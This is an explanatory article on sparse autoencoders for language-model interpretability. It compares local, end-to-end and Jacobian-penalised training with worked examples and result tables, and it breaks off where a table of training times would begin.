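# End-to-end and Jacobian sparse autoencoders: training features on what the network computes

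## Sparse autoencoders and the interactions between their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, use SAEs to break language models into parts that a person can read, called features. The usual method trains an SAE only to copy the activations accurately while using few features at a time.

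Two groups have tried to tie the features more closely to what the network computes. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained features to preserve the model's final output. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bristol added a penalty that pushes each feature at a layer's output to depend on few features at its input. Both methods could affect how many dependences between features someone has to read before they can explain a computation.

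### The residual stream, the MLP and the trouble with neurons

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs at every position a probability for each possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, 768 numbers long in the small model GPT-2 small. A stack of layers then updates that vector. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which most papers call the multilayer perceptron or MLP and which works on one position at a time. Each block adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, accordingly write a layer as two additions:

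x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns it into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

The MLP itself is two matrices with a simple nonlinear function g between them:

MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

A common choice for g is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of g are the neurons. They seem like the natural thing to interpret, because g acts on each one separately, which gives training some reason to align a meaningful property with a single neuron. That reason does not apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate them all, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and leave every output unchanged.

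Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and interpretability researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

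The leading explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping directions cause interference, since one active feature also registers as slight activity in others, but rare features are seldom active together and the ReLU can filter out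 small errors.

Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from this. A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Some researchers still analyse networks in terms of neurons, as the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows.

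### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that superposition is roughly right, and that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a long list. An SAE tries to recover the list. It has an encoder, which takes an activation vector x and computes a value for every feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from those values. In the form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give:

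f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is the list of feature activations, σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and x̂ is the SAE's copy of x. Each column of W_dec is the direction d_i of one feature, so x̂ is a fixed offset plus f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ and so on. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and it has many more directions than x has dimensions. Braun and colleagues used 46,080 features for GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a ratio of 60. Many papers call these features latents. Treating a feature as a single direction is an assumption, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry.

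With so many directions available, accurate copying alone would be easy and would say little. The standard loss therefore has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Ideally S would count the active features (L0), but this count changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. The original substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations' absolute values.

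The L1 penalty makes a feature's activation too small, even if the SAE has identified the feature perfectly. If only one feature is present on a token, with strength a along a direction of length one, the loss for an activation f is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Dividing every activation by ten and multiplying every direction by ten would also cut the penalty tenfold without changing the reconstruction, so training usually holds each direction at length one.

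A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest feature activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to minimise reconstruction error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found that on GPT-2 small this reconstructs better than ReLU with an L1 penalty at the same number of active features. TopK also lets the experimenter set that number directly. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others while the average stays fixed. The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets activations below it to zero.

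### What researchers measure

L0 is the average number of features active per token. Reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the original activations and the SAE's reconstructions of them. Alive features are dictionary entries that activate at least once over a large sample of text, and the rest are called dead. The sample size varies between papers, which makes their counts hard to compare. Braun and colleagues count a feature as dead if it doesn't activate for 500,000 tokens, while Gao and colleagues use 10 million.

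None of these shows whether the SAE's copy is good enough for the model to use. To test that, researchers run the model with the copy in place of the real activation and measure how much worse it predicts text. The standard measure of prediction is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. The cross-entropy loss increase is the loss with the copy minus the loss with the real activation.

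*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports all four numbers for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. With a dictionary of 4,096 features they are:

| L0 | Reconstruction error | Alive features | Cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3.34 | 62.2% | 0.579 |
| 38 | 2.62 | 75.9% | 0.365 |
| 75 | 1.98 | 87.9% | 0.221 |
| 626 | 0.12 | 25.6% | 0.007 |

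An increase of 0.579 is large, because it means the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 1.8 on (geometric) average. With 626 active features the increase almost disappears, but only about 1,050 features are then alive, and more than half of them are active on a typical token, which is hardly sparse. A bigger dictionary of 65,536 features reduces the increase to 0.378 at the same L0 of 19, but it leaves more features to read, with about 14,400 alive compared with about 2,500 in the small dictionary.

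Cross-entropy looks only at the token that happened to come next. KL divergence compares the two whole distributions. If p is the original model's distribution and q the distribution with the copy inserted, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. Imagine a vocabulary of three words, *mat*, *sofa* and *roof*. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model with the copy gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

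KL = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069 ≈ 0.085

Identical distributions give zero, and anything else gives a positive number. The order matters a little: swapping p and q here yields 0.092.

The example also shows how the two measures can disagree. If the next word turns out to be *mat*, the copy raises the cross-entropy by 0.336. If it turns out to be *roof*, the copy lowers it by 0.693, and the SAE seems to have improved the model when its error only happened to favor the word that came next. Such an error does not lower the KL divergence, which equals the average increase in cross-entropy on text whose words follow the original model's probabilities.

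### From features to pairs of features

Every measure so far concerns one SAE at one place in the model, but a computation runs between places. To study what an MLP does, Farnik and colleagues put one SAE on its input and another on its output. To get from input features to output features, one decodes the input features into an activation vector, passes it through the MLP, and encodes the result. An input feature and an output feature have an interaction, or edge, if a small change to the input feature's activation changes the output feature's activation. Interactions vary in strength, so counting them requires a cutoff. Farnik and colleagues measure the strengths with derivatives (the Jacobian of their title).

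Several different numbers are called sparsity, and they are easy to confuse. One is the number of features active on a token, called L0, which is k for a TopK SAE. Another is the number of interactions between features on a token. With k features active on each side, at most k × k pairs can interact, or 1,024 for k = 32, the setting that Farnik and colleagues use. A third is the number of pairs that interact anywhere in the data. Two dictionaries of 32,000 features each allow 32,000 × 32,000 pairs, a little over a billion.

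A small L0 limits the number of interactions on one token but does little to limit the total across all tokens. A single token can use at most one millionth of the possible pairs, but a million tokens that never reused a pair could use all of them. The true total should be lower because real text reuses pairs and dead features take part in none, but how much lower has to be measured and can't be worked out from L0. If each token involved only 50 interactions, but almost always a different 50, the network would be easy to interpret on any one sentence and very hard to summarise. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of dictionary size, so it grows faster than the number of features when larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones on both sides.

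The k × k limit applies to the MLP, which processes each position separately. With attention, a feature at one position can depend on features at every earlier position, so the number of candidate pairs grows with the length of the text.

Even when each feature has a clear meaning, an analyst needs to read the pairs of input and output features to learn how the MLP computes one from the other. Suppose that one input feature marks French text, another marks a question, and an output feature makes the word *pourquoi* more likely. All three are active on a French question, whether the MLP builds the output feature from the French feature alone, from the question feature alone, or only from both together. These mechanisms behave differently on a French statement or an English question, so predicting the difference requires knowing which edges exist. Bricken and colleagues set a related requirement,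 that a useful decomposition should let us interpret a feature's effects on later layers as well as the conditions under which it is active. They describe breaking a model into components as "just the beginning" of the work.

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them. They also explained that polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to analyze, because when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore built circuits from interpretable features instead of neurons and attention heads. This makes it possible to consider the 25 connections separately, but there are just as many of them, and someone still has to find out which ones matter.

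The number of feature interactions someone must examine depends on what they want to explain. To explain one output on one prompt, they need only the interactions on that prompt's tokens. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* produces graphs of these interactions for individual prompts. To explain what a feature is computed from in general, they need all of its interactions across the data.

The standard loss penalizes neither pair count. Its two terms depend on the copy and on the activations at a single site, and when two SAEs are trained separately, neither loss refers to the other SAE. Farnik and colleagues describe ordinary SAEs as having sparse features on either side of the MLP and a dense graph between them. *SCALAR* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for interactions, describes the same problem in SAEs at successive layers. It reports that earlier features needlessly affect several later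 ones, which makes the circuits that researchers extract larger.

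## Why reconstruction error came to look like the wrong target, 2023 to early 2024

An SAE trained to minimise reconstruction error learns nothing about how the rest of the network uses the activation it reconstructs. During 2023 and early 2024, a number of interpretability researchers came to see this as a flaw. Their work is now dated, because they used small models and SAEs that later training methods have improved on, but it explains why researchers tried the alternatives.

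### Variance and use

In a simple example, an activation varies along two perpendicular directions. Its value along the first, the idle direction, is +10 or −10 with equal probability, giving a variance of 100, but no later layer uses it. Its value along the second, the deciding direction, is +1 or −1, giving a variance of 1, and the output depends only on this value. The model gives the word *yes* a probability of 0.9 and *no* a probability of 0.1 when the value is +1, and the reverse when it is −1.

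Suppose an SAE has only one feature. Along the direction it leaves out, its best reconstruction is the average, zero. Squared errors along perpendicular directions add up, so the omitted direction contributes its whole variance to the loss. If the value along the deciding direction is zero, the model gives *yes* and *no* a probability of 0.5 each, assuming its log-odds are proportional to that value.

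| Direction the SAE keeps | Reconstruction error | KL divergence at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 0.368 |
| Deciding | 100 | 0 |

Reconstruction error favours the idle direction by a factor of 100, and the model then gives the same answer whatever the text was.

An SAE with two features could copy both directions, so the argument applies only when something limits what the SAE can represent. The dictionary may be too small, or the sparsity penalty may suppress weak features even when the dictionary has plenty of room. The L1 penalty subtracts λ/2 from each activation, so at λ = 4 a feature of strength 10 gets an activation of 8, while a feature of strength 1 gets zero, however much the output depends on it. Braun and colleagues, who made the case against reconstruction error most directly, accept that training on it would do no harm if activations came from a small, finite set of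 true features, because the SAE would then find them all.

Bricken and colleagues had seen the risk in 2023. They noted that their features could in theory reflect structure in the training text without any relevance to the network's function, and they treated this as something to check after training. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one of their features is active. When they removed that feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. Since the SAE had never had access to the model's output, this was independent evidence that the network uses the feature. (Anyone who trains on the output gives up this particular check.)

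Training a sparse autoencoder to minimize reconstruction error does find features that matter to the network's computation. The complaint is that the autoencoder may use much of its capacity on unimportant features and miss some important ones.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons. In larger dictionaries, several narrower features tend to replace a single feature from a smaller dictionary. They call this feature splitting. Even their dictionary of 4,096 features has several for Arabic script. One is active on the prefix *al-*, the Arabic "the", exactly where the main Arabic feature is inactive. Another responds to the first half of characters that the tokenizer cuts in two.

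Splitting has at least two possible explanations. The network may have many similar features pointing in nearly the same direction, which a small dictionary merges. Alternatively, the sparsity penalty may create these features. Suppose the network has one feature for French and one for questions, each of strength 1, in perpendicular directions. On a French question, the two features incur an L1 penalty of 2. A dedicated "French question" feature, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. An SAE with spare capacity therefore lowers its loss by adding this composite, even if the network has no separate feature for French questions.

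The composite also complicates the analyst's work, because a later feature that depends only on French now needs one edge from the French feature and another from the composite.

Braun and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a dictionary is large enough to give every data point its own entry. That SAE would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature, but nobody would learn anything from it. Still, splitting alone doesn't prove that the narrower features are useless. The text that follows *al-* differs from the text that follows other Arabic tokens, so distinguishing the two can help a language model predict the next token. Measuring a feature's effect on the output is necessary to determine whether the distinction it makes is useful.

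### The error term in sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues built a way to look. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with 64 times as many features as dimensions. They then wrote each activation as

x = x̂ + ε

where ε is whatever the SAE failed to copy, and treated ε as one more node in the network's computation, alongside the features. The sum is exactly x, so the model behaves as before, and anything that the SAE missed has to pass through the error node, where one can measure it.

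Their main test was subject-verb agreement. For example, with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", the metric is the log probability of *are* minus that of *is*. A node's effect is how much the metric changes when the model runs on "The teacher" with only that node set to its value on "The teachers". Measuring this for every node would be slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between the two values. The nodes whose effects exceed a threshold form the circuit, and a similar estimate selects its edges.

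To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every node is set to its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Across four kinds of agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because an error node counts as one node even though it is an entire vector, and Marks and colleagues accept that it can't fairly be compared with a neuron. They also had to raise the threshold to get a circuit that a person could annotate. The circuit they studied in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", has 86 nodes and a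 faithfulness of only 0.21.

They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. Yet the errors account for only 1–15% of the activations' variance. Braun and colleagues cite this work for the observation that a significant amount of the causal effect runs through the errors instead of the features, but they don't quantify it.

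The quality checks that Marks and colleagues ran on their SAEs point the same way. Here are two neighbouring layers:

| SAE | Variance explained | L0 | Cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output, layer 1 | 85% | 69 | 0.06 |
| MLP output, layer 2 | 99% | 88 | 0.11 |
| Residual stream, layer 1 | 85% | 54 | 0.45 |
| Residual stream, layer 2 | 96% | 108 | 0.55 |

In both pairs, the SAE that explains more of the variance harms the model's predictions more. The comparison isn't controlled, because a given amount of error may matter more in layer 2 than in layer 1, but it shows that variance explained is a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour an SAE preserves.

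I doubt that any of this settles whether the target was wrong or the SAEs were just not very good.

 

Marks and colleagues noticed that when they used better SAEs, a smaller share of the total effect went through the error nodes, so better training on the same loss might have reduced the problem. Their features were also good enough for practical use. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. On balanced test data, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. They then examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the task. Agreement with profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

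### Codebook features: training on the output by changing the model

By October 2023, *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) had trained sparse dictionaries on the model's own predictions, with a bottleneck inserted at every layer of a transformer. Each bottleneck compares the activation with a long list of code vectors, picks the k codes with the highest cosine similarity, and passes on their unweighted sum, so a code is either on or off.

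The training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on text plus a reconstruction term, which is there mainly to limit the length of the code vectors. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without this term the vectors can grow and make training unstable.

The cross-entropy term updates the whole model along with the codes, but the model's loss is still higher than without codes. A language model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 2.41 on Wikipedia text after ordinary fine-tuning. With 8 active codes per attention head, its loss was 2.74, about the same as an ordinary model of 160 million parameters (2.72). With 64 codes, it was 2.55. But the codes have clear effects on the model's output. When Tamkin and colleagues switched on the codes they had identified with football, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%.

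They had also tried leaving the model fixed and training the codes on reconstruction alone, and found that this performed significantly worse. That comparison changes both the loss and whether the model can adapt to the codes, so it does not isolate the effect of using reconstruction error. Letting the model adapt is also a problem for anyone who wants to understand an existing model, because they end up studying a different one. The end-to-end method of May 2024 keeps the model frozen and trains only the SAE.

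One of the models Tamkin and colleagues trained uses a single active code out of 10,000 at each bottleneck. Only one pair of codes can interact between two bottlenecks at a given position, but 100 million pairs are possible across the whole dataset. They expected sparse codes to help researchers find circuits across layers, and left this to future work.

### The Local Interaction Basis: looking for sparse interactions directly

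In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) took interactions between features into account when searching for the features. Apollo Research published this paper in the same month as its end-to-end method, and Dan Braun and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill worked on both. The paper assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, the opposite of what an SAE assumes. If so, finding the features takes only a change of coordinates, not a large dictionary.

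The method works backwards from the last layer and makes two changes of coordinates at each one:

1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The method drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the others to a variance of 1.
2. For every data point, the method computes how much each feature in the next layer changes when each direction in this layer changes slightly. It stacks these tables of derivatives and applies a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how strongly the next layer responds to them. Directions with no effect drop out, and the others get a scale that matches their effect.

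In the example of the idle and deciding directions, the rescaling gives both a variance of 1. The derivatives along the idle direction are all zero, so the method discards it and keeps the deciding direction.

The decomposition should also make interactions sparser. It gives the sparsest possible interactions for a single data point, but for a whole dataset it is a guess that Bushnaq and colleagues have not proved to be the best choice. They compared it with PCA alone by deleting edges, weakest first, and counting how many they had to keep for the model to perform nearly as well as before.

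It worked fairly well on toy models. One was a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which they trained five times from different random starts. Over the five runs, around 14 features in its middle layer seemed irrelevant to later computation in the PCA coordinates, compared with 3 in the new coordinates. This is some evidence that trained networks have idle directions, though this network was very small. The new coordinates needed fewer edges across the attention layer in all five runs, but across the MLP in only three.

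The results were cleaner on a simple image classifier. The new coordinates needed fewer edges at every layer in every run, and in the run described in most detail, 25 edges between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Each layer also had a single direction that separated animals from vehicles. Correcting its value using the true labels raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

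On language models the method failed. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions track position in the text, and most of the others that Bushnaq and colleagues looked at have no clear meaning. They could delete 80–95% of the edges before the cross-entropy loss rose by 0.1, but the same was true of PCA, and the method's advantage over PCA was slight and noisy. Two sets of 768 directions have about 590,000 pairs between them, so even deleting 95% of the edges would leave an analyst about 29,000 to read for one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues also call the 0.1 increase in loss relatively large.

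The gain over PCA was more consistent on TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model for which they could also use more data. They decided against a bigger run on GPT-2 small because even deleting 90% of edges instead of 80% would not have been enough for the kind of analysis they wanted.

They guess that their starting assumption was wrong, and that language models do have more features than dimensions. That seems plausible, and they add that SAE features seemed to them easier to interpret than their own. Another possible reason is that they ranked edges by strength over the whole dataset, which can make the graph look dense even if each token uses only a few edges. They hoped to extend the method to dictionaries with more features than dimensions. SAEs have such dictionaries, and the Jacobian penalty of February 2025 adds derivatives between layers to their training.

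## Training on the model's output: the end-to-end method of May 2024

Apollo Research's other paper of May 2024 kept the SAE's large dictionary and ReLU encoder, which the Local Interaction Basis did not use, and changed only what training minimises. The SAE has to replace an activation with one that leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged, but it doesn't have to copy the activation accurately. Braun and colleagues call this an end-to-end SAE, and they call the ordinary kind, which trains only on reconstruction at its own layer, a local SAE.

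*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* defines a feature as functionally important if it matters for explaining the network's behaviour on its training distribution. The paper predicts that an SAE that prioritizes such features should preserve the model's predictions with fewer active features per token and fewer features in total. The evidence is better for fewer active features per token than for fewer features in total.

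### How one training step works

Each step takes a batch of text and does the following:

1. Run the original model on the text, and keep the activation vector a at the chosen layer and the output distribution y at every position.
2. Encode a into feature activations f, and decode them into a copy â, as in any SAE.
3. Put â in place of a and run the remaining layers on it, which gives a second output distribution ŷ.
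4. Compute the KL divergence between the two distributions, and add a penalty on the feature activations.
5. Send the gradient of this total back through the remaining layers to the SAE, and update only the SAE's weights.

The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. The gradient still passes through the later layers, so it depends on how they use each part of the copy. Attention carries information forward, so an error in the copy at one position can change the predictions at later positions, and the gradient includes those effects too.

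### The three losses

Braun and colleagues compare three versions:

Local: ‖a − â‖² + φ Σ f_i

End-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ f_i

End-to-end with downstream reconstruction: KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ f_i + β/(L − l) Σ_k ‖â_k − a_k‖²

Each loss uses the same L1 sparsity penalty. The ReLU makes every f_i zero or positive, so the sum needs no absolute values. The penalty's weight φ is the sparsity coefficient λ divided by the number of dimensions, which is 768 for GPT-2 small. In the third loss, l is the SAE's layer and L is the number of layers in the model. The vectors a_k and â_k are the activations at a later layer k, without and with the SAE in place, and β sets the weight of their difference.

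Because training minimizes the KL divergence rather than the cross-entropy on the actual next token, it does not reward an SAE for making the model predict text better than the original model does.

The difference between the local and end-to-end losses is easiest to see in the gradient for one active feature. Changing its activation f_i slightly moves the copy along the feature's direction d_i, so the gradients are

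local: −2(a − â)·d_i + φ

end-to-end: g·d_i + φ

where g is the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the copy. Under the local loss, a feature stays active if the copy would otherwise miss enough of the activation along its direction. Under the end-to-end loss, it stays active if removing it would move the output far enough from the original. In the earlier example with an idle direction and a deciding direction, no later layer uses the idle one, so g has no component along it. The gradient for an idle feature is then just φ, and training pushes its activation down to zero, however much the activations vary along that direction.

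The plain end-to-end loss measures only the final output, so the copy might produce the right output through computations in later layers that the original model doesn't perform. For example, it might use a transformation in a later layer that normally serves another purpose. An analyst who read those features would be learning about a computation absent from the original model. This concern proved justified, since the plain end-to-end SAEs caused much larger errors in later layers than local SAEs did and learned different features from one random seed to the next.

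The downstream reconstruction term is meant to keep the later layers close to their original activations, but it also restores some of the incentive to represent directions that don't affect the output. Each block adds its result to the residual stream, so if the SAE drops such a direction at layer 6, the direction is normally still missing at layers 7 and 8, and its absence adds to the squared error there. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage less important features. They deliberately left out reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can discard whatever the later layers would not have preserved.

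β determines how much this third loss differs from the second. They set it to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10, and halved the KL term whenever they used this loss. They did not tune the combination much, and suggest that other weightings, or including the SAE's own layer in the loss, might work better. Their training library, *e2e_sae*, lets users combine any of these terms.

### The experiments

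Most of the experiments use GPT-2 small, with one SAE at a time on the residual stream just before the attention block of layer 2, 6 or 10 (the twelve layers are numbered from zero). Every SAE started with 46,080 dictionary entries and trained on 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens, about 410 million tokens in total, from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Braun and colleagues measured the loss increase on 500 other samples, on which the unmodified model has a cross-entropy loss of 3.139.

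The researchers made most of their design choices to get the best results from the local SAEs, then used the same choices for the end-to-end ones. Any resulting bias should have favoured the local SAEs. Some groups reset dead features during training, but the researchers did not, because they were unsure how resetting would affect the kind of features an end-to-end SAE finds.

The same λ has a different effect in each loss, because the first term of the local loss is a squared distance between activations, while the first term of the end-to-end loss is a divergence between probabilities. To make the comparison fair, each type of SAE was therefore trained at a range of λ values, which gives a curve of loss increase against L0 for each type. The types can then be compared at about the same loss increase or at about the same L0. These two comparisons lead to different conclusions about the total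 number of features.

### Fewer active features on each token

Here are the SAEs that Braun and colleagues chose for their similar loss increases:

| Layer | SAE | L0 | Alive features | Cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41k | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22k | 0.020 |
| 2 | With downstream reconstruction | 36.2 | 18k | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26k | 0.144 |
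| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22k | 0.145 |
| 6 | With downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15k | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33k | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25k | 0.131 |
| 10 | With downstream reconstruction | 70.2 | 25k | 0.144 |

A loss increase of 0.144 lowers the probability of the correct token by about 13% on (geometric) average. At layer 6, the local SAE needs 69.4 active features per token to keep the increase that small, and the plain end-to-end SAE needs 27.5. The SAE with downstream reconstruction uses 36.8 but has a smaller loss increase, so it would probably need fewer to match the other two. At layer 10, both end-to-end SAEs increase the loss slightly more than the local one does, so the table slightly overstates their advantage. Even so, at all three layers the local SAE uses roughly twice as many active features as the end-to-end SAEs, or more.

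The second comparison holds L0 roughly constant:

| Layer | SAE | L0 | Alive features | Cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 18.4 | 18k | 0.101 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 18.6 | 20k | 0.043 |
| 2 | With downstream reconstruction | 17.9 | 15k | 0.039 |
| 6 | Local | 42.8 | 21k | 0.228 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 39.7 | 25k | 0.099 |
| 6 | With downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15k | 0.124 |
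| 10 | Local | 74.9 | 28k | 0.202 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25k | 0.131 |
| 10 | With downstream reconstruction | 70.2 | 25k | 0.144 |

Braun and colleagues report that, at a given L0, both kinds of end-to-end SAE increase the loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAE does. This figure applies only to layer 6, and they obtained it by interpolating between trained SAEs with an L0 of 50 to 300. The ratios are similar at layer 2 (43% and 39% in the table) but higher at layer 10 (65% and 71%), so the improvement at layer 10 is considerably smaller.

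An SAE trained to preserve the output unsurprisingly preserves it better than one trained without access to it. Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They reply that an explanation of a network ought to account for as much of its performance as possible, so performance is the right thing to aim at. That is a reasonable defence of the target, but the cross-entropy result still isn't independent evidence that the features are better, because an SAE that learned a shortcut through the later layers would also score well.

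The size of the gap still suggests that local SAEs don't put the most useful features first, since training on the output would otherwise have gained little. The gap also doesn't seem to be due to chance. Braun and colleagues lacked the computing power for statistical tests over many seeds, but when they repeated some runs with a second seed, L0 and the loss increase barely changed.

They found the same advantage for the plain end-to-end SAE when they placed it halfway through the eight layers of TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Both models are tiny by current standards. Every SAE was on the residual stream, so these experiments don't show whether the method would help as much on an MLP's output.

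### Fewer features in total?

The number of alive features matters to an analyst who wants to know how the model works in general, not just on one prompt. Braun and colleagues claim that end-to-end SAEs need fewer of them, and the first table supports this. For similar loss increases, the local SAE has more alive features than either alternative at every layer. At layer 2 it has 41,000, compared with 22,000 for the plain end-to-end SAE.

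In the second table, where L0 is about equal, the plain end-to-end SAE has more alive features than the local one at layer 2 (20,000 against 18,000) and layer 6 (25,000 against 21,000), and fewer only at layer 10. This doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues' claim, which is about the number of features needed for a given level of performance. The plain end-to-end SAE performs much better here, and at two of the layers it uses extra features to do so. But someone who reads only that end-to-end SAEs require "fewer total features" could easily expect a smaller dictionary at any setting.

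The evidence is stronger for the SAE with downstream reconstruction. At all three layers in the second table, it has a slightly lower L0, fewer alive features and a smaller loss increase than the local SAE, so it would not be at a disadvantage whatever the comparison held constant.

The number of alive features also depends heavily on how the SAE is trained. Raising λ from 0.8 to 4 at layer 2 cuts the local SAE's alive features from 41,000 to 18,000. Starting with a larger dictionary leaves more features alive. In early tests on TinyStories-1M, a dictionary five times the number of dimensions, instead of 60 times, still gave a good trade-off between L0 and loss, with fewer alive features.

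The learning rate also affects the number of alive features. Braun and colleagues noticed that SAEs with larger gradients during training tended to end up with fewer alive features. At layer 6, the average gradient for the SAE with downstream reconstruction was 27 times as large as the local SAE's. They therefore tried higher learning rates, which reduced the number of alive features needed for a given loss increase in all three SAE types. Up to a point, raising the rate only slightly worsened the trade-off between L0 and loss. They kept the lower rate of 0.0005 for the main experiments because higher rates could make L0 creep upwards during training.

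Some of the difference between 26,000 and 15,000 alive features at layer 6 may come from the training dynamics rather than from the local SAE having to represent unimportant things. The training dynamics probably don't explain all of it, because at layer 10 the SAE with downstream reconstruction had smaller gradients than the local one and still finished with fewer alive features (25,000 against 33,000). Higher learning rates also seemed to help the end-to-end types more than the local type, so their advantage might grow with better tuning.

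So far, these results give only upper limits on how many pairs of features could interact. If two places in the network both had the L0 of the local SAE at layer 6, about 4,800 pairs could interact at a single position. The limit is about 760 with the plain end-to-end SAE's L0 and about 1,350 with downstream reconstruction. Across the whole dataset, the limit falls from 676 million pairs with the local SAE to 484 million with the plain end-to-end SAE and 225 million with downstream reconstruction. When L0 is held equal instead, the plain end-to-end SAE raises the dataset-wide limit from 441 million to 625 million. Braun and colleagues trained each SAE separately and did not count how many of these pairs actually interact.

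### Training time and the baseline

End-to-end training is slower. On a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor from Nvidia, Braun and colleagues recorded these times, given here in hours:

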